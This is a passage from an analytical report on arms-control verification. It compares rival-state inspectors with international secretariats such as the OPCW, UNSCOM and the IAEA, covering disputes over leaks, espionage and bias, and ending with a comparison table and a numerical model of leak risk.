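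Most accounts of the failure blame Russia. A 1996 policy report, *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, traces the failure to a dispute over factories that Russia said it had converted to civilian production. Russia argued that these plants were no longer a threat and should not face routine inspections. American officials worried that Russia could convert them back.

In *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction*, Khripunov and Parshall (1999) give more weight to the Russian defence ministry, which took control of the destruction programme after 1994. The ministry was slow to supply data and did not respond when Washington tried to bring the agreement into force. This criticism does not come only from the American side, since Khripunov had been a Soviet arms control negotiator.

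After Russia joined the OPCW in 1997, it argued that the bilateral agreement had "outlived its usefulness" and would cost more than OPCW inspections, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for the US Congress (Bowman, 2002). The United States still wanted the agreement. Congress had made some of its aid for destroying Russia's chemical weapons depend on progress towards it, and American intelligence officials thought Russia's declarations were incomplete.

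Moscow thus preferred international inspectors to American ones, although in 1961 it had demanded the troika on the ground that no official could be neutral. Washington preferred rival inspectors. But Russia may have just wanted fewer inspections. The OPCW would inspect under the Convention in any case, and American inspections would have been additional unless the Executive Council agreed to scale back the OPCW's.

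The converted factories are better evidence of a preference, because the Convention required Russia to open them to OPCW inspectors for ten years after conversion. Russia had resisted much the same intrusion from the United States, but accepted it from an international body under rules that applied to every member.

According to the Congressional Record, some American senators wanted a condition that would have stopped the United States from ratifying the Convention until the President certified that Russia was complying with the 1990 agreement. The Senate struck out the condition in April 1997 and approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, so the United States joined the international system without getting the bilateral one.

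### Destroying the stockpiles

The Convention requires the OPCW to be present whenever a state destroys chemical weapons, as Kelle (2007) explains in *From Paper to Reality*. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States 28,575 tonnes, together nearly all of the world's declared stocks. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017, and the OPCW's *Russian Federation* page records that the organisation verified the destruction. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023.

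By then, Secretariat inspectors had worked at American chemical weapon sites for 26 years, longer than rival inspectors worked under any one missile treaty. They had also watched Russia destroy the world's largest chemical arsenal. Among all the cases, this is the strongest evidence against the view that great powers refuse on principle to let international staff near their weapons.

Both governments argued with the OPCW, mostly about money. Under the Convention, the state that owns the weapons pays for the inspections, so its bill depended on the daily cost of an inspector. The United States and Russia wanted to divide an inspector's annual salary by 365 days. Other members proposed dividing it by the days an inspector actually works. With about 220 working days in a year, the owners' method makes each day roughly 40 percent cheaper. They got their way, and the other members paid the difference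 through the OPCW's general budget. Kelle considers the sums almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons.

A more technical dispute concerned when a weapon counted as destroyed. Inspectors could check what was in a tank, but governments had to negotiate how to classify it. Russia treated its nerve agents in two stages, first neutralising them with another chemical and then mixing the residue with asphalt. It wanted to count the agent as destroyed after the first stage, although its agreements with the OPCW counted it after the second. By its own count, Russia had destroyed about 16 percent of its most dangerous weapons by late 2006, and it had to reach 20 percent by the following April. Other members were inclined to accept the Russian method, partly because Russia agreed to let inspectors verify the second stage too.

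When both countries fell behind the original deadline of 2007, they also agreed to let representatives of the Executive Council visit and check whether they were doing all they could to finish. These representatives came from member governments, so the two powers were showing their plants to other countries' diplomats as well as to the secretariat.

This openness supports only limited conclusions. Khripunov and Parshall describe the stockpiles as weapons that neither side still made and both considered militarily irrelevant. Since 1985, before the Convention existed, American law had required the United States to destroy its stock. Learning that a depot held sarin did not show an inspector how to make a better weapon, whereas measurements of a plutonium pit could reveal its design.

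The inspectors also checked only what the two states had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A state can more easily open a depot of old shells to inspectors if the programme it most wants to hide is somewhere else.

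### Limits in American law

Congress passed its law on OPCW inspections in October 1998. It contains no ban on particular nationalities. When the President decides whether to refuse an inspector, the U.S. Code directs him to give "great weight" to three grounds:

- the inspector has belonged to, or taken part in, a group involved in terrorism;
- the inspector has done something that would be a felony under American law;
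- the inspector's presence would endanger the national security or economic well-being of the United States.

No court may review the decision. The last ground is broad enough to cover nationality if a President wants it to.

The year before, the Senate had considered requiring the President to refuse every inspector from a country on the terrorism list. This was another of the five disputed conditions on ratification, and Bowman records that the Senate struck out all five by roll-call vote. Nine years later Congress imposed such a rule on the IAEA. Because the United States has barred certain nationalities from one international inspectorate and declined to bar them from another, it is hard to treat the bar as a settled judgment about international staff.

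Neither the United States nor Russia is publicly known to have refused an OPCW inspector because of nationality, but this is weak evidence that they never have, since states need not explain refusals. The best-known refusal of an OPCW expert was by Syria and concerned one individual. From 2021 Syria would not give a visa to the senior technical expert on the team examining its declaration, and the OPCW would not send the team without him.

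Congress was much stricter about what inspectors could reach. Under the U.S. Code, the President may deny any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, a right the Convention does not contain. Bowman reports that critics objected to this power because using it could put the United States in breach of the treaty, and its mere existence would encourage other countries to copy it. The IAEA had agreed to the national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol, but the OPCW's other members never agreed to the President's power to deny inspections.

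If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must also get a criminal search warrant. To get one, it must show a judge probable cause to believe that a violation has taken place, which is hard to show before the inspection meant to find that out.

The U.S. Code forbids sending samples collected in an OPCW inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. Inspectors can still analyse samples on site with their own equipment. If the result is disputed, the material would normally go to independent laboratories in several countries, but under this rule only American laboratories could examine it. An honest American laboratory would probably reach the right answer, but it would have trouble convincing Russia.

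This restriction makes sense if Congress feared leaks. A competitor can learn which catalyst a company uses from a few millilitres taken at its chemical plant. Other parts of the law also protect companies from leaks. Inspectors may not see pricing, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it, and the site's owner decides who takes a sample. A firm that loses trade secrets through an OPCW employee can seek compensation from the American government.

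An FBI agent must accompany each OPCW team, except at the plants that destroy chemical weapons. Congress added this exception in 2000. OPCW staff were at those plants continuously, so the FBI would have needed to keep agents there continuously too. The plants also had the Army's own security.

### The challenge inspection nobody requests

The challenge inspection is the Convention's most powerful tool because a member can request one anywhere in another member's territory. The requesting state may send an observer, but the inspected state can refuse the observer. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the three decades since the Convention took effect.

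Under the Convention, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request for a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has 36 hours to take the inspectors to the edge of the site, and up to 72 more to negotiate where the boundary runs. So five days can pass between the first notice and an inspector going inside. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime, but five days is long enough to clean a laboratory. Under START, by contrast, the host had nine hours to get inspectors to a missile base after they named it.

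The inspected state may then use managed access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A state determined to cheat could probably use these rules to make a visit inconclusive.

A state that requests an inspection of another state takes several risks. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that an independent body has cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence to tell inspectors where to look, and it can expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. The United States doubted Russia's declarations for years and raised its doubts in private talks, which carried none of these risks.

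Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asks why the United States bombed suspected Syrian chemical sites in April 2018 without first requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited one target, a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, twice under a separate Executive Council decision, and had reported nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden argues that a challenge inspection would have been lawful and might have uncovered evidence before the missiles destroyed it.

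His own account suggests why Washington might have doubted this. Syria, citing security, had delayed the first Barzah visit until more than five weeks after the notice, and the team did not see every area. In addition, most chemical attacks in Syria used chlorine, which is legal to possess for industrial purposes, so an inspector who found a cylinder of it would still have had to prove what it was for.

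The secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection on its own. The OPCW depends on members to request access to suspect sites, and a state can break its obligations and keep the inspectors out, according to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2021) by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against Russia and Syria. No government has wanted to take responsibility for sending inspectors, so the failure to use challenge inspections is weak evidence of whether states trust OPCW staff.

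### Removing a Director-General

In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who had run the organisation since it opened. They had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. The United States led the campaign to remove him, which Bowman calls a concerted effort over six months. The State Department accused him of disdain for the Executive Council and of mismanaging the organisation's staff and money.

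Bustani gave a different reason. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the Bush administration was preparing its case for war. American officials denied that this was why they wanted him out. The timing fits his explanation, but other governments had also complained about his management, and the United States could have had both motives.

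He appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2003 it ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. The judges held that an international official's independence would mean little if governments could dismiss him whenever they chose.

The Bustani case shows that even a neutral official can be pressured by the threat of losing his job. His removal gave later Directors-General a reason to avoid angering the United States, which paid about 22 percent of the OPCW's budget. There is no direct evidence that any of them changed a finding as a result, but a Russian official should still have considered the possibility.

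The United States accepted the inspectorate even though it distrusted the Director-General. It did not expel the inspectors from its destruction plants or threaten to leave the Convention. The inspectors could measure how much nerve agent went into a furnace in much the same way under any Director-General.

### Salisbury

Russia's most serious quarrel with the OPCW began with the nerve agent attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. Britain invited OPCW experts to take their own samples. On 12 April the organisation confirmed that Britain had correctly identified the agent and said it was of high purity, but did not say who had made it.

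At an Executive Council meeting on 4 April, Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain under OPCW auspices, but only six members voted for it, with 15 against and 17 abstaining. A British official compared the idea to letting an arsonist investigate his own fire. From Russia's point of view, a rival was running the investigation with the OPCW's authority behind it.

Ten days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory working for the OPCW had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that NATO countries had once possessed, and implied that the OPCW had hidden this. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the outside laboratories' work, and that the substance had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. Such control samples are a normal precaution in forensic chemistry. The episode shows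 how easily a state can turn a confidential quality check into an accusation when the public has never heard of the procedure.

Russia was trying to learn about the investigation by other means. On 13 April Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague. The Russians had parked a rented car at the hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The Netherlands expelled them that day and made the case public in October. Russia denied attacking the organisation.

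Under START, Russia would have had a report signed by its own inspectors, but at the OPCW it depended on a secretariat that it accused of bias. Russia apparently tried to break in to get the secretariat's files. The attempt doesn't show that the accusation was true, because a state that had carried out the poisoning would also have wanted the files.

### The power to assign blame

Until 2018 the OPCW's investigators in Syria could say whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW had been responsible for identifying the attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in the Security Council.

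Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision required a two-thirds majority. Russia argued that the Convention gave the secretariat no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame.

The legal argument has some merit, because the Convention's text does not mention attribution. Supporters answered that members had a general power to act on questions of compliance, which plainly included finding out who had broken the treaty's central rule. Russia's main concern was probably the loss of its veto, since at the OPCW it has one vote, like every other member. FDD notes that Russia had been able to delay the organisation's work but not to stop it.

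### The Douma documents

The most damaging dispute concerned an attack on 7 April 2018 that killed about 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. It also judged that two gas cylinders found in or on nearby buildings could have fallen from the air.

Two months later someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. WikiLeaks later published emails and drafts in which a second inspector complained that editors had removed or distorted findings that weakened the case for a chlorine attack. Russia and Syria cited the documents as proof that the OPCW had altered its conclusions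 to suit the Western governments that had bombed Syria.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leak. In February 2020 it found that the two men had broken their duty of confidentiality. Arias said they had not seen all the evidence, since much of the analysis was done after their involvement ended, and that they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The inquiry examined how the documents were leaked and did not re-examine the science, so it could not settle whether the two men were right.

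In January 2023, the team created by the 2018 vote gave a stronger answer. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team commissioned new studies of the damage and the chemistry, and considered the theory that someone had staged the attack but found no solid support for it. Syria and Russia rejected the report. The published evidence makes the OPCW's conclusion much more likely than the alternative, but the organisation would have persuaded more people if it had published its answer to Henderson's calculations when they first appeared.

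The two sides had meanwhile switched positions on Bustani. In October 2020 Russia, then president of the Security Council, invited him to speak in support of the dissenting inspectors. The United States, Britain and their allies on the Council blocked him, so the Russian ambassador read Bustani's statement instead.

Disputes like this are unlikely with rival inspectors. If an American officer had disagreed with his team's report on a Russian base, he would have told his superiors in Washington. But a secretariat depends on its reputation for impartiality, so evidence of an argument among its staff can do it real harm even when the majority is right.

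### Russia off the Executive Council

In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, where it had held a seat since the OPCW began. Ukraine, another candidate from the same region, won a seat. Russia kept its vote in the full conference of members but lost its vote in the Council, which oversees the secretariat and would rule on any request for a challenge inspection of Russian territory.

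The war in Ukraine gave the OPCW further reasons to treat Russia as a suspect. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. That November the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected near the front contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Convention forbids in warfare. It did not say who had used the gas, because it can assign blame only for attacks in Syria or when a member asks for help with an attack on its own territory.

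In Syria, the fall of President Assad in December 2024 gave OPCW inspectors a cooperative host for the first time. In 2025, they began visiting suspected sites with the new government's help, where they could look for stocks still unaccounted for after years of consultations with Assad's officials.

Nearly all of Russia's complaints about bias have concerned the OPCW's findings on attacks in Syria and England. Russia raised no comparable objection to the staff who watched it destroy 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The OPCW certified that work before the worst disputes began, so Russia never had to decide whether to keep admitting inspectors to its weapon sites while calling their organisation a tool of the West. Russia has nevertheless stayed in the Convention, which still requires it to open its declared chemical industry to OPCW inspectors.

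## Leaks from international inspectorates: UNSCOM in Iraq and the IAEA in Iran

In 2018, Russian officers tried to break into the OPCW's network from a car outside its headquarters. American intelligence had easier access to UNSCOM, the international inspectorate in Iraq in the 1990s, because the United States was lending it people and equipment.

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire and remained under sanctions, so the case doesn't show what a great power would accept. But it is the best-documented example of a government using an international inspectorate to spy.

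UNSCOM was good at its job. By 1999 it had accounted for all but two of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*), and had uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq hid until 1995. But it depended heavily on governments, which lent it most of its staff, kept paying them, and supplied many of its leads through their intelligence agencies. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, said it was "no secret" that UNSCOM included intelligence officers (Sutterlin, 2001, *Interview with Sergey Lavrov*).

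### What Washington confirmed

Iraq kept moving banned items to hide them from inspectors. The security units that moved them also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved the idea, and in 1996 inspectors began carrying the scanners around Iraq, in backpacks, according to Time.

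According to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*, UNSCOM could not decode the recordings, so they were carried by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States. By the time analysts had translated a warning that inspectors were coming, the inspection was over, but the recordings helped UNSCOM learn how Iraq hid things.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that relayed the signals to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Washington gave UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, what it considered relevant. It kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government.

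American officials confirmed this only after the press had reported parts of it. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that on 6 January 1999 they acknowledged receiving information as a by-product of inspections. Within two days they had also confirmed the eavesdropping. They said that they had been helping UNSCOM find weapons, and that anything else they learned was a bonus and had been of little use.

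That defence is partly convincing, because UNSCOM's chairman had authorised the interception, and nobody could listen to the units hiding the weapons without also hearing Saddam's bodyguards. Ekeus says he warned Security Council members about this overlap in early 1997.

But UNSCOM had lost control of the information it was collecting. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions and had been "denied access to the data", according to a memo that Gellman (1999) quoted in the Washington Post. After the American takeover, some UNSCOM officials suspected that the NSA was holding back relevant material, and Washington eventually arranged for them to inspect the raw intercepts. An inspectorate that has to ask a member government what its own operation found can't promise the host country that the information will stay within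 the inspectorate.

### What it did not confirm

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post published a more serious allegation. Gellman (1999), citing unnamed officials and documents, reported that the American technicians who built UNSCOM's radio relay stations in Iraq were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept Iraqi army communications. UNSCOM had been using the relays since March 1996, with Iraq's consent, to send pictures to Baghdad from its cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites.

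If this is true, it was a different kind of operation. The army traffic had little to do with banned weapons. Neither Ekeus nor Butler knew about the antennas, although Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer. One official said Washington wanted its own access to Iraqi communications and did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating.

Ekeus doubted the report. He said the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians, who took them apart all the time, would have noticed an extra antenna. The State Department's spokesman would neither confirm nor deny it. In January a senior official had flatly denied to reporters that the United States had put agents on UN teams, but in March the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA all declined to repeat the denial. Their refusal makes the report more believable but doesn't confirm it.

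Other claims rest on weaker evidence. Ritter, who had resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998 and was writing a book, said that the CIA had worked closely with the commission since 1992. The January press reports also said that information obtained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. CBS News reported that an American spokesman later denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone towards "regime-change activities", but his statement did not rule out its use in choosing targets.

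### How UNSCOM ended

UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The first detailed reports of spying appeared about three weeks later, so they did not cause the withdrawal, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years and now claimed that the press had proved it right.

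Russia demanded Butler's resignation and a UN investigation of the reports of spying, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But in 2001 Lavrov told Sutterlin that Russia had deliberately ignored the spying, because the real offence was Butler's report that Iraq was not fully cooperating. The United States used that report to justify the bombing, and Lavrov alleged that American officials had received it three days before the Council's members did. In either case, Russia thought Butler was serving the United States.

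The Inter Press Service reported that France joined Russia and China in calling for an end to intrusive inspections. All three already favoured easing the pressure on Iraq, and Lavrov freely admitted that Russia wanted Iraq to repay its debts. Vest and Madsen (1999) also alleged that France and Russia had themselves used inspectors as spies, in which case the American spying is unlikely to have shocked them.

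On 17 December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, and Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq*, the Chinese ambassador accused UNSCOM of deceiving the Council and acting without its permission. He and Lavrov spoke more about Butler's conduct and the bombing than about espionage.

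### Staff on the UN payroll

The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April put most of them on the UN payroll. UNMOVIC could still use experts paid by governments, but only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval.

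This reform made inspectors less likely to pass information to their own governments after a mission, which had been an ordinary kind of leak. The American official who denied in January 1999 that there were agents on UN teams added that Washington had, of course, debriefed its people afterwards. An officer on loan from an army that pays him and decides his next promotion has strong reason to answer its questions, while a UN employee has less reason to answer his government's and breaks his terms of employment if he does. The reform was less effective for the outside specialists whom UNMOVIC kept on a roster and hired for particular inspections, because many of them presumably had employers to go back to, even though they signed UN contracts too.

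The reform would not have stopped the operation that Washington confirmed, because Ekeus had approved the scanners and inspectors on UN salaries could have carried them too. Another rule in the plan, that intelligence should flow only from governments to UNMOVIC, addressed the problem more directly. Amorim, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the Council's review of the Iraq inspections, had recommended this in March 1999. But the plan also let UNMOVIC tell intelligence agencies what it particularly wanted to know, and such requests reveal a good deal about what inspectors have found.

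The payroll rule also would not have kept antennas out of the relay stations. The protection against that was the plan's requirement that UNMOVIC's own technical staff install and maintain the equipment. But they would still have needed the skill to find something that, if Gellman's sources were right, both UNSCOM and Iraqi counterintelligence had missed.

UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, promised to "throw them out" if he found members of his staff working for other agencies, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*. This threat depended on his being able to detect them. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003, too short a time to show whether its employment rules worked. Blix later said he suspected that someone had bugged his office and his home in New York. Employment rules don't protect against bugging, because it can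 be done without an agent on the staff.

### Iran's accusations

Iran's complaint about the IAEA is graver than Iraq's about UNSCOM because it involves deaths. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials said the killers might have learned about their targets from the IAEA. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said that someone had blown up the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit there the next morning. The timing is weak evidence of a leak at most, since inspectors often made unannounced visits.

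Iran made the charge more specific in June 2025. It said its intelligence service had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. Iranian media published some of them and said they proved that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. On 12 June the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing more scientists, including Abbasi-Davani. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. A senior member of parliament then claimed that Iranian officials had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes.

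Iranian officials also accused the Director General, Rafael Grossi, of giving Israel a pretext with his critical report to the Board. Grossi replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had started the war, and that it contained little new. This was a reasonable answer to the accusation about the report, but it did not address the names.

The agency's rules would forbid passing names to Israel. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA may not give information it obtains through safeguards to any state, organisation or person. The main exceptions are for staff who need it and for specific information that the Board needs. The exception for the Board is large because the Board has 35 member governments, and journalists usually have the agency's confidential reports on Iran within hours of their distribution. These reports have described how much uranium Iran had enriched and what equipment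 it was running at each plant, so Israel could learn this without a spy inside the agency.

Israel also had other ways to find the names. In 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that included Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist widely regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. These other sources don't rule out a leak from the IAEA, but they make the killings poor evidence of one.

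As of October 2026, no independent investigation is publicly known to have confirmed Iran's charge or authenticated the documents behind it. Israel did share material from the stolen archive with the IAEA. An inspector who asks an Israeli official to clarify a document may reveal something by asking, as UNMOVIC's inspectors could have done with their questions.

There is better evidence of leaks from the agency to other governments. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had been intercepting phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. In May 2025 the IAEA told its Board that Iran, the government that complains most about leaks, had itself collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years earlier.

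### Known and unknown recipients

Colonel Lebedev's hosts knew that whatever he saw would go to Moscow, so they could decide beforehand what to cover up. A host can't do this with a secretariat inspector, because it doesn't know who will see his report. Officially the report goes to Vienna or The Hague, but it may also go to a government the host can't identify, or a member state may take it from the secretariat's files without the inspector's knowledge. A cautious host will therefore plan for the worst recipient it can think of, which for Iran is Israel, even if the inspector is honest, because he can't prove that he is.

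The relay stations show how hard it can be to trace the recipient of a leak. According to Gellman's sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. By their account, British intelligence intercepted the message and asked the NSA about it, but the NSA did not explain, even though Britain was Washington's closest intelligence partner.

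A rival can also secretly share what its inspectors see with its allies, and the host would have trouble finding out. But the host at least knows which government to blame and can close its own bases to that government's inspectors. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States to withdraw. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and accepted it because they thought they were unlikely to be discovered. When they were, UNSCOM suffered most of the damage.

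Checking passports would not have helped Iraq much either. Iraq presumably knew that the technicians who built the relays were American, but, if the report was true, it did not know that they worked for American intelligence.

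## What explains the difference across the cases

Access seems to have depended more on what the inspectors came to see than on who employed them. The United States and Russia have let each other's officers count their missiles, and they have let international staff watch them destroy their nerve agents. Neither country let any inspector see a bare warhead in any of these cases.

| Case | What inspectors checked | Who inspected | Who got the information | Host's right to refuse an inspector | Outcome |
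|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1958–1963 | Nothing; the plans covered signs of secret tests | Nobody; the last plans mixed both blocs and neutrals | An international commission, on paper | Could demand a replacement for anyone who abused his privileges | A partial ban without inspections |
| INF, START and New START, 1988–2020 | Missiles, launchers, bombers and covered warheads | Rival officers | The rival government | INF: yes. START: only after an indictment, a conviction or an expulsion | Three decades of inspections, now over |
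| IAEA in the weapon states | Civil nuclear material | IAEA staff | The IAEA and its Board | Yes, without a reason | Few facilities, still under inspection |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Plutonium from warheads, on paper | IAEA staff, on paper | The IAEA, as a pass or fail | No agreement in force | A design and no inspections |
| Uranium purchase, 1993–2013 | Weapons uranium during dilution | Rival monitors | The rival government | Monitors came from a list of 100 | Russia delivered all 500 tonnes |
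| OPCW in the United States and Russia, since 1997 | Chemical weapons and chemical plants | OPCW staff | The OPCW and its members | Yes, without a reason | Both destroyed their declared stocks |
| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998 | Banned weapons and suspect sites | Staff mostly on loan from governments | The UN and, secretly, the United States | None | Withdrawal and replacement |

The great powers have made little visible use of their wider freedom to refuse secretariat inspectors.

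### Nationality

If great powers mainly feared certain nationalities, they should have found the missile treaties the hardest to accept, because those treaties required inspectors to be citizens of the main enemy. The best evidence for the nationality explanation is the American ban on IAEA inspectors from countries on the US terrorism list, but the United States never applied that ban to OPCW inspectors.

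Iraq is a better test, because it objected to inspectors of one nationality while inspections were under way. In November 1997 it expelled the American members of UNSCOM's teams and said the others could stay. UNSCOM withdrew nearly everyone in protest, and the Americans returned about a week later, after Russia intervened. Iraq said the Americans were spying for Washington. An inspector's nationality was the best clue Iraq had to where its secrets were going, but a poor one, since UNSCOM's radio recordings also went to Britain and Israel.

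Nationality seems to matter mainly as a clue to who will get the information, which under START the host already knew.

### Leaks

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an international inspectorate could in theory protect a host's secrets by inspecting a site and telling the other side only whether the host was complying. But they add that the host may fear its adversary will infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM.

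Other research is more optimistic about secretariats. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often have intelligence about another state's violations but don't disclose it because they want to protect their sources. Governments can share this intelligence with an international organisation that is able to keep it secret. In a draft chapter of their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson compare such organisations to bank vaults. They report that sensitive information rarely leaks from the ones they studied, partly because governments give it only to a few vetted staff.

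One official said his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the systems useful for keeping everyone else out.

This research applies only loosely to inspections. A government that gives the IAEA a satellite photograph of someone else's reactor chooses what to share and can withhold anything too sensitive to risk exposing. A government that hosts an inspection has much less choice about what it reveals. Confidentiality protections that a few skilled intelligence services can defeat are also little use to the United States if it is worried about Russia and China. They are more useful for hiding a warhead design from countries that have never built one.

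Leaks can also come from member governments. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear programme that it said came from officials of a country critical of the programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) said the leak was just what critics of the IAEA's use of intelligence had feared. But Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but critical to effective verification, so the IAEA can hardly stop using it.

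Fear of leaks clearly shaped the rules for secretariat inspectors, such as the American ban on sending OPCW samples abroad. But hosts restricted rival inspectors in similar ways, for instance by covering warheads during START inspections. So fear of leaks explains why hosts limit what inspectors see, but usually not why they would prefer one kind of inspector over the other. It could explain that preference when a secret would be worth more to third countries than to the rival.

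### Putting numbers on a leak

Suppose a state must choose who will inspect a secret site. It would lose 10 if its rival learned the secret and 4 for each of five other states that learned it. If the rival's officers inspect the site, the rival is certain to learn the secret, but we assume it tells nobody. In return, the state may inspect the rival's sites, which is worth 8. Rival inspection therefore leaves the state with a net loss of 10 − 8 = 2.

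Alternatively, a secretariat could do the job. If the secret leaked to all six states, the host would lose 10 + (5 × 4) = 30. If the probability of that leak is *p*, the expected loss is 30*p*. The secretariat is worse for the host only if 30*p* is more than 2, so *p* must exceed about 6.7 percent.

These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the choice:

- **The secret is a warhead design.** The rival already has warheads, but the other five states do not, so the loss for each of them might be 40. A leak to everyone would then cost 210, and the secretariat is worse if the risk is above about 1 percent.
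- **The host gets no inspections in return.** A visit from the rival now costs the full 10. The secretariat is the better choice unless the risk of a leak is above 33 percent.
- **The secretariat inspects the rival too.** If the host values those inspections at 6, the secretariat costs 30*p* − 6, and the risk would have to exceed about 27 percent to make it the worse choice.

A state could therefore prefer rival inspectors for its warheads and international inspectors for its nerve agents, even if it trusted both groups equally. The risk of a leak also grows over time. If the secretariat has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret each year, the total risk passes 6.7 percent in the seventh year.

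The example leaves out one of Iraq's worries, that the host may not find out about a leak. A host that can't observe *p* has to estimate it, and one well-publicised scandal could raise its estimate for every inspectorate.

### Bias

Moscow has also accused the IAEA of bias, as it did other international bodies when it proposed the troika and in the disputes over Salisbury and Douma. In late 2011 the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, based partly on intelligence from member states. Moscow objected, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Russian diplomats had begun to speak of "intelligence-driven" safeguards.

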